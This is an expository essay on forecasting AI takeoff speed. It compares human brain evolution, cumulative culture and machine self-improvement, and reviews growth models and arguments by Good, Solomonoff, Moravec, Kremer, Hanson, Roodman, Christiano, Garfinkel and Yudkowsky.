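# Human evolution, cultural accumulation and machine self-improvement as arguments about AI takeoff speed

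## Takeoff speed and the three processes being compared

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how fast that happens, and it matters because it determines how much time developers and governments would have to test AI systems and respond to them. No complete takeoff has happened, so forecasters have looked for earlier processes that resemble one.

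People who debate AI takeoff speed have drawn mainly on two precedents. One is the evolution of the human brain along the hominid lineage, the line of species leading to modern humans after the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. The other is cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people pass on and add to until it exceeds what any individual could invent alone. They use these precedents to forecast recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion".

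### What "fast" can mean

The word "fast" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One way to define takeoff speed is by calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary by the research group AI Impacts in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

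Takeoffs can also differ in the shape of their growth curves. A ten-year takeoff could bring steady progress throughout, or little change for nine years and nearly all of it in the tenth.

A jump is a sudden departure from the previous trend. A natural way to measure its size is to count how many years of progress at the old rate it skips.

A takeoff can be short without any sudden jump in capability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, where each spot on the face is hardly higher than the spot a millimetre away, but skiing down is still dangerous. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that gradual progress will lead from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them in about three years. He expects continued gradual progress to produce significantly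 superhuman systems within another year.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount each year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity x, which gives dx/dt = kx². The solution, x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), reaches infinity at the finite date t = 1/(kx₀).

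In the table, all three quantities start at 100 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year, with continuous compounding in the exponential case.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 4 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 6 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

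The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Yet after two years the linear, exponential and hyperbolic quantities are at 120, 122 and 125. If the measurements were slightly noisy, nobody could tell which curve the data followed. This is a persistent problem for anyone who infers the shape of growth from early data.

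No physical quantity reaches infinity. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before the date at which the formula reaches infinity, bending the curve into an S. They name recursive self-improvement as the factor that could in principle make AI capabilities grow faster than exponentially, but concede that the point at which friction would set in is unknown.

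The shape of the growth curve also depends on what is measured, so a claim that AI is growing exponentially needs to name the quantity. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms running on it, has been growing about tenfold a year. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute, ability grows linearly. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows exponentially.

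### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require an agreed measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year without first doubling over a complete four-year interval. If output never doubles within a year, neither label applies.

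Even a "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary economic standards. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's test identifies abrupt acceleration, so the hyperbolic quantity in the table counts as a slow takeoff even though it reaches infinity within a decade. It doubles between years 2 and 6, and its first one-year doubling begins only at year 8.

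A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a small difference in AI growth can decide whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces as much as humans do, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the economy has since grown from about 1.01 units to 2. Ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half a unit, and the economy would have grown by only about half over the preceding four years. That takeoff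 counts as fast, though a person living through either would notice little difference.

AI Impacts applied a generalised version of the test to the past, looking for any doubling of world output in n years that had no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, with no known earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The industrial revolution is not on the list, so by Christiano's standard it was a slow takeoff. The prehistoric data are sparse, and for the farming case AI Impacts had to extrapolate from earlier growth, which at a constant yearly amount would have taken about 45,000 years to double output.

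Takeoff speed is also distinct from the date when advanced AI arrives, which forecasters discuss as "timelines". A takeoff could begin next year and last for decades, or begin in 2060 and last a week. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives separate forecasts for the two, using milestones such as the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence. But for a given difficulty of building advanced AI, a gradual takeoff tends to make it arrive sooner, because weaker systems are already useful enough to speed up research and attract money. Many readers take "slow takeoff" to imply a later arrival, so the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

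### Genes, culture and machines

The three processes all produce variants, keep some of them and build on what they keep. They differ in how.

| | Genetic evolution | Cumulative culture | Machine self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and reshuffling | Techniques, tools, ideas, ways of organising | Code, model designs, training data, stored results, chips |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction of whole organisms | Learners, who copy some practices and drop others | Developers, automated tests, paying users |
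| What a successor inherits | Genes, but no skills learned in life | Whatever others teach, show or write down | Exact copies of code, trained parameters and data |
| How long a cycle takes | About 30 years in humans, 25 in chimpanzees | From minutes to a childhood or longer | From moments, for reusing a stored result, to years, for new hardware |

The figures for human and chimpanzee generations come from *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes*, a genetics paper. If they also held for extinct ancestors, the hominid lineage has gone through roughly 180,000 to 250,000 generations since the split. In each generation, selection acted on the whole animal. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, stress that a single gene usually influences many traits, so a change favouring one attribute is likely to disturb others that matter as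 much. Natural selection cannot test one part of a brain in isolation, whereas an engineer can test one component of an AI system and leave the rest alone.

Culture lets people inherit improvements that others made during their lives, which genes cannot transmit. The quality of the copying matters a great deal. The archaeologist Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, cites experiments in which active teaching, especially in words, helped people pass on the skill of making stone tools.

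Genetic and cultural evolution also overlapped in human history. Key describes a loop in which a useful practice spreads, individuals whose bodies suit it leave more descendants, and the population comes to depend on the practice still more. For instance, cutting food with stone flakes reduced the work of chewing, so smaller teeth and jaws were sufficient. Better food may in turn have freed energy for a larger brain, which may have allowed more complex foraging. Much of this remains conjecture, as Key says of several of the proposed loops.

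Genewein and colleagues divide machine self-improvement into three mechanisms. First, AI systems can improve the code and hardware designs of their successors, which corresponds to genetic change. Second, they can produce data, proofs, tools and notes that save later systems effort, which corresponds to culture. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own play, while its design stayed fixed. Third, they can specialise and divide labour, and the resources this saves can support a larger and still more specialised group. Their human example of specialisation is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food, no matter what books he had.

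Genetic change, culture and cooperation, or their equivalents, may contribute in very different proportions in AI than in humans. Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation produced most of humanity's recent progress. AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own design, so Genewein and colleagues think the equivalent of genetic change could contribute much more. They also warn that a loop that produces variants quickly may stall or degenerate unless it can identify the better ones just as quickly.

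### The human record in outline

The last column gives the share of the time between the split and today that remained at each event, assuming the split happened 6 million years ago.

| Event | Years ago | Time still to run |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 5.5–6.3 million | 100% |
| Earliest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 55% |
| Start of the main growth in brain volume, three- to fourfold overall | 2.0 million | 33% |
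| Cumulative culture visible in stone tools | 600,000 | 10% |
| *Homo sapiens* | over 300,000 | 5% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Industry | 300 | 0.005% |

The date of the split comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. It fits poorly with the fossils, since Tattersall and colleagues list *Sahelanthropus*, a possible member of the human line, at about 7 million years ago. The tool dates come from Key and mark the oldest finds, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, but Key estimates statistically that toolmaking began about 3.9 million years ago. The Oldowan, a more regular tradition of striking flakes from stone cores, appears from about 2.9 million years ago, and hand-axes appear from about 1.76 million years ago.

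Our species originated over 300,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026), based on fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The paper also describes possible ancestors from Casablanca, dated to about 773,000 years ago. Farming began in the Fertile Crescent, where the first Neolithic culture dates to roughly 11,700 to 10,500 years ago, according to *The Natufian Epipalaeolithic and Pre-Pottery Neolithic in the desert of northern Arabia*. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* counts a dozen places where domestication arose independently and puts the end of the farming age at 300 years ago, a round number.

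Brain volume is the only quantity in the table that researchers can measure across nearly the whole span. Tattersall and colleagues give about 350 millilitres for the earliest species, 405 for the average chimpanzee, 825 to 959 for the species usually grouped as *Homo erectus*, and 1,330 for people today. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) finds that the rise was uneven, with almost no growth until 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, almost none again until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. The typical change from one generation to the next was about as large as the changes biologists measure in living species.

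Specialists disagree about how hominin brain size increased. Tattersall and colleagues see an irregular record, shaped more by the fate of whole species than by steady selection within them. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports that brains grew within each species, and grew faster in later ones. Forecasters can therefore cite a study for either smooth acceleration or long pauses broken by bursts, whichever they prefer.

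Brain volume also does not track what people could do. Tattersall and colleagues find no increase in brain size when the first stone tools appeared. They put the average brain volume of *Homo sapiens* in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended at about the time farming began, at 1,499 millilitres, which makes the modern brain about 11 per cent smaller. A further increase in brain volume therefore cannot explain the rise of industry.

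### The form of the argument by analogy

An argument from these processes to AI has this basic form: a past process had feature F, and its growth followed pattern G. AI development also has F, so it will probably follow G.

One argument for a fast AI takeoff is that shorter cycles of change lead to faster growth. Culture can change several times within one human generation, and human abilities grew far faster under culture than under genes alone. AI systems can revise themselves on even shorter cycles, so by this argument they should improve even faster. The argument sounds reasonable, but each of its steps can fail.

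The past process may not have had F in the sense that matters. One person can copy another's technique quickly, but an improvement worth copying might take centuries to appear, and it is unclear whether the "cycle" is the time spent copying or the time between improvements.

G may also have had some other cause. Hominids were making stone tools by 3.3 million years ago, and presumably learning the skill from one another within a lifetime, but the evidence Key cites for dependence on cumulative culture goes back only about 600,000 years. For the roughly 2.7 million years in between, short cycles of learning produced no comparable build-up of culture. Something else was needed, and language, larger brains and division of labour are all candidates.

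AI development may have F only in some parts. Software can change in minutes, but Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed must wait for their experiments to finish, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacture without limit.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion rests on one or two past cases, and AI differs from both in ways that could outweigh the resemblance. Exact copying might let AI improve faster than culture ever did, and slow evaluation might hold it back. Even a good analogy is better at suggesting the direction or shape of a change than its rate. For example, we can't work out from a 30-year human generation how many months an AI system would need to double its abilities.

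## Human history as a series of growth accelerations, 1965 to 2008

I. J. Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2013) quotes that paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

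Good's paragraph gives no growth rate. At most it establishes that each machine can improve on the last, which is compatible with almost any path of growth. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more capable and each later gain is half the one before, improvement never stops, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. If every redesign instead adds 10 per cent and takes a year, capability grows exponentially and doubles about every seven years, which is slower than computer hardware improved in Good's time. To show that an explosion would follow, Good needed a further premise about how large the improvements are and how quickly they follow one another. Later writers looked for it in the economics of computing and in the long-run history of human population and output.

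### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive reasoning, started from a measurable trend in the cost of computing power, which he took to halve about every four years. Human computer scientists had produced that trend. If an equal number of machines could do the same research alongside them, progress should be twice as fast and the cost should halve in two years.

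Ord (2026) gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The tenth doubling, which makes the computers about a thousand times faster than at the start, comes about a day and a half before the four years are up.

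Solomonoff's own model also includes a budget. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Let R be yearly spending on machine researchers, in units of what it would cost at the starting price to match the whole human community. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

According to the first equation, spending adds researchers at the current price. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Setting A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, reproduces the four-year halving when c = 1. Combining the two equations gives

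dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² term eventually dominates, so the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive budget. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays that date by only 17 years.

To estimate when the infinity would come, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and would cost $100 million by 2025. If society spent $10 million a year on them from 2025, the infinity would come in about 2036. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down near that date, not as something that would happen, but he thought the community very likely to grow a hundredfold before then. Nearly all of that growth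 comes late. On this budget, the equation gives a community about twice its original size after five years, 12 times after ten, and 100 times only about six weeks before the infinity.

The result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of research. If each doubling in Ord's version needed 50 per cent more research than the last, the intervals would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years and growth would be only exponential. Ord notes that chip makers have needed ever more labour and capital to keep up their pace, and that the series has a finite sum only if the time for one cycle falls towards zero. Solomonoff, however, thought that a large machine's productivity might rise faster than its hardware, because its parts could share everything in full detail, whereas scientists have to put their ideas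 into words to share them.

### The narrow gap between exponential and infinite growth

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how far one could weaken an assumption like Solomonoff's before the infinity disappeared. He began by supposing that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, and V reaches infinity at a finite date.

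Moravec considered V = exp(W) too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. But knowledge still reached infinity in a finite time under much weaker assumptions, such as speed growing only as the square of knowledge. Growth became merely exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge.

In a second note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the equation dx/dt = x^(1+1/n), starting from x = 1. The solution, x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n, becomes infinite at t = n, so any exponent above 1 produces an infinity in finite time, though it may be far away. For something that initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the infinity is 10 years away with an exponent of 2, 20 years with 1.5, a century with 1.1 and a thousand years with 1.01.

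A narrow family of curves lies between these curves and the exponential, growing faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Moravec's example is dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), whose solution is a double exponential, x(t) = exp(exp(t) − 1). The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth. According to Ord, Kurzweil reasoned that progress depends on the number of researchers times the productivity of each, and that productivity might rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could contain infinite knowledge, and believed that historical data already showed double-exponential growth.

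The distinction would matter little to anyone living through it. Starting again at 10 per cent a year, Moravec's double exponential multiplies the quantity by about 6 in 10 years, 600 in 20 and 190 million in 30. Whether the exponent is above or below 1 matters much more, but Moravec and Kurzweil had no direct evidence about that, because machines were not yet doing research. Humanity, however, had been through a similar loop, since for most of history discoveries had increased the number of people who could make further discoveries.

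### Kremer's model of population and ideas

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Christ and found that it became infinite in 2026. Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they were evidently joking in part, since they chose Friday 13 November as the date. The curve implied that the population growth rate would keep rising, but it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Still, the curve had fitted about two thousand years of estimates, which called for an explanation.

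In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined Thomas Malthus's theory that technology limits population with the idea that more people make more inventions. His derivation has four steps.

1. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land: Y = Ap^α. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/p = Ap^(α−1), which falls as population rises.

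2. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where the two are equal. Solving Ap^(α−1) = ȳ gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Kremer suggests one-third as a generous value for 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology, and a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

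3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = gp, where g is the research productivity of one person.

4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Substituting step 3 gives (dp/dt)/p = kp, where k = g/(1−α), and so dp/dt = kp².

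The number of people added each year is thus proportional to the square of the population, which makes growth hyperbolic. The population would become infinite after a number of years equal to one divided by the initial annual growth rate. In Kremer's data, for example, world population was 610 million in 1700 and grew by 0.33 per cent a year over the next half-century. One divided by 0.003316 is 302, so the population would become infinite in 2002. The table compares the actual population, in millions, with exponential and hyperbolic growth from that starting point.

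| Year | Actual | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 610 | 610 | 610 |
| 1800 | 900 | 850 | 913 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 1,003 | 1,214 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,184 | 1,811 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | 1,398 | 3,567 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 1,596 | 15,900 |

In 1800 and 1850 the hyperbolic figure is within 2 per cent of the actual one. By 1990 it is three times too high, while the exponential figure is 70 per cent too low.

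Starting in 1700 makes the model look better than it is. If the model held exactly, the growth rate divided by population would be the same in every period. The next table shows that ratio, calculated from Kremer's data, and the date when a projection from each starting year would have had population become infinite.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people | Calculated infinity |
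|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% | 663,000 BC |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% | AD 12,200 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% | 2000 BC |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% | AD 1790 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 2002 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6% | 1974 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% | 2020 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2010 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 2035 |

The ratio of growth rate to population is fairly steady from 1700 onward, but varies by a factor of 20 before that. Growth was much faster in large populations than in small ones, but we can't conclude from the early figures that it was proportional to population.

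Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those with larger starting populations later had faster growth in technology and population, which is evidence about the mechanism as well as the curve. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian half of the model on data up to 1500. They found that technology and land productivity had no significant effect on income per person, which fits Malthus's theory that extra output goes into supporting more people.

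The model also withstands the common objection that inventions get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Kremer considered a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With land's share at one-third, the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3). The exponent in Moravec's equation would be 5/3, still above 1.

The acceleration ended when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so discoveries no longer led to more discoverers. AI might restore this link, since an economy could spend its extra output on more machine researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives models like Kremer's as one reason to take seriously the possibility of growth above 30 per cent a year. It also reports that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about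 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson saw a different pattern in much the same record. He divided history into growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth that each gave way to a much faster one. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this model to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, reasoning that a human economy could not begin until some land animal had hands and a large enough brain. His preferred version has the following figures, with the last column calculated from the others.

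| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Each date marks when a mode came to outweigh the earlier ones, so farming is dated to 4856 BC even though people had already been farming for thousands of years. The date for industry is so late because Hanson's formula allows gradual transitions as well as sudden ones. In his fit, farming replaced hunting suddenly, which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, and the changeover took centuries.

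To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier transitions did. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, and dividing it by the earlier speed-ups of 246, 152 and 144 gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. Starting from that figure, the farming and industrial speed-ups give three to five and a half weeks. The forecast is therefore a doubling time of roughly a week to a month. In Hanson's illustration, a transition becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 it has multiplied world output more than all the growth from 2 million BC to 2040 did.

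The forecast is less well supported than the 54 estimates make it look, because it rests on three ratios, one of which compares two different kinds of quantity, the size of animal brains and the output of hunters. It also depends heavily on how Hanson combined the modes. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. That sum splits the industrial era into a mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

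Hanson's own statements of the forecast varied too. In June 1998, in a message headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In another version of his abstract, he gave a doubling time measured in days, but wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. Hanson's formula implies that the world economy should double about every 12.5 years in 2020, the midpoint of the industrial transition. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

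To estimate when the next growth mode would arrive, Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next one replaces it. Based on hunting and farming, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting growth differently moved these dates to 2067 and 2075, and basing the estimate on animal brains gave 2072 or 2120.

Hanson's account of how a transition happens may be more useful than his numbers. A new mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the new rate, and the whole economy speeds up only once that sector is large. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. So before the next transition, we should find a small part of the economy that is doubling very quickly. Hanson's candidate was computer hardware, which was doubling every one to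 two years.

### A single curve or a few steps

Growth accelerates continuously in Kremer's model and in jumps in Hanson's. David Roodman tested the continuous version using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks such as plagues and wars also affect it. When he simulated history 10,000 times from the same starting point, the actual path mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

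Roodman regards the infinity as a warning that something missing from the model will become important, and he doesn't expect output to become infinite. Even the growth projected before that point looks doubtful. His smooth curve has world output rising from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11 per cent a year for 18 years.

He also checked whether the model could have predicted later growth from earlier data. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when he fitted the model to all the data up to the previous date. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the model's predictions. Such runs should be rare if a single process with independent shocks produced the whole record. They suggest that the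 19th century broke with the past, as Hanson's account requires, and that growth has lately fallen behind the long-run trend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind that trend.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the ancient data could support any such test. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found archaeological data somewhat more trustworthy and weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. He concluded that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition would explain the evidence at least as well.

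Changing one population estimate is enough to remove the ancient acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew by an average of 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 per cent a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed down.

Output estimates have the same difficulty as population estimates. Hanson took most of his output series from the economic historian DeLong (1998), whose estimates of income per person draw on figures that begin in 1820. For earlier periods, DeLong estimated income from population growth. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For most of history, Kremer, Hanson and Roodman were fitting curves to closely related population estimates, so their agreement that growth accelerated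 is not three separate findings.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for a slow takeoff, accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism of the data but not his conclusion. He replied that if the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are unreliable, they aren't evidence for either continuous acceleration or jumps. Continuous acceleration, he argued, needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of three exponentials and better fits the period since 1500, when the data are best. He suspected that people believe in separate revolutions mainly because historians have traditionally described the past that way. Garfinkel gave those descriptions more weight, because foragers, farmers and industrial workers seemed to him to have increased output in such different ways that a change in the growth rate between them would not be surprising.

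This disagreement matters more for AI takeoff than the date of any predicted infinity. Continuous acceleration implies a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since a four-year doubling of the world economy would come before a one-year doubling. A jump from 15-year doublings to two-week ones could skip the intermediate stage, depending on how gradual the changeover was. Christiano thought it probably would not skip that stage, because he imagined an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. By the time that sector made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later about 10. The ancient data are too poor to settle the disagreement, but both sides agree that growth has become dramatically faster at least once. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if a new mode caused that change, another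 could follow.

### Economic output and the ability of one system

Population and world output are totals for all of humanity, so they can grow enormously while individuals stay much the same. World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019 in Roodman's data, but human brains did not get larger. We therefore cannot infer how capable any one AI system would be from a forecast that output will double every two weeks, because the economy might consist of a vast number of machines that are each about as able as a person.

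Hanson examined a similar case in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), where firms run software copies of human brains as workers and the economy doubles in a matter of months. Yudkowsky observes that Hanson did not try to model a worker smarter than any existing human, or what would happen if that worker could design an even smarter one.

Conversely, a single system might become far more able than any person while the economy went on growing at 3 per cent, if the system were new or its owners had made little use of it. The change would then show up late in world output. Good's argument was about the ability of a machine that designs other machines, and a long series of output figures can't show how quickly that ability would grow. For this reason, Yudkowsky proposed studying directly how much extra problem-solving ability a mind gains from each improvement to itself. He also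 objected to choosing one set of past events as the model for the next.

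## The hominid record as evidence of returns to intelligence, 2008 to 2013

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men took the rise of humans over other apes seriously as evidence about AI, but they disagreed about what had caused that rise.

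### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this might work, then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of further tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come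 from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson thought that an AI working alone would have the same trouble. He had already made the argument on a mailing list in 2006. In *Two draft papers*, he observed that a person can share ideas within one head far more easily than with other people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share, because one person innovates much more slowly than the whole economy. An isolated AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally. Hanson kept this view for years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of the scenario he doubted, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources and pull ahead of the world through a single big software innovation.

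Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. His post *Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched natural selection for billions of years and must predict what hominids will do. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids, so they should be about 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. That prediction was badly wrong, and Yudkowsky suggested several possible reasons, including learning that compounds during childhood and a threshold in the nature of thinking. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted the next day, he sketched a chain of changes. Modelling other minds might have led to modelling one's own, then to language and politics, and politics would have strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. He admitted that fossils provide little evidence of what happened in what order.

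The dialogue shows that sensible extrapolation from past rates can fail completely, but it does not estimate how likely such a failure is to happen again. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that the dialogue's main purpose was to stop people from dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd.

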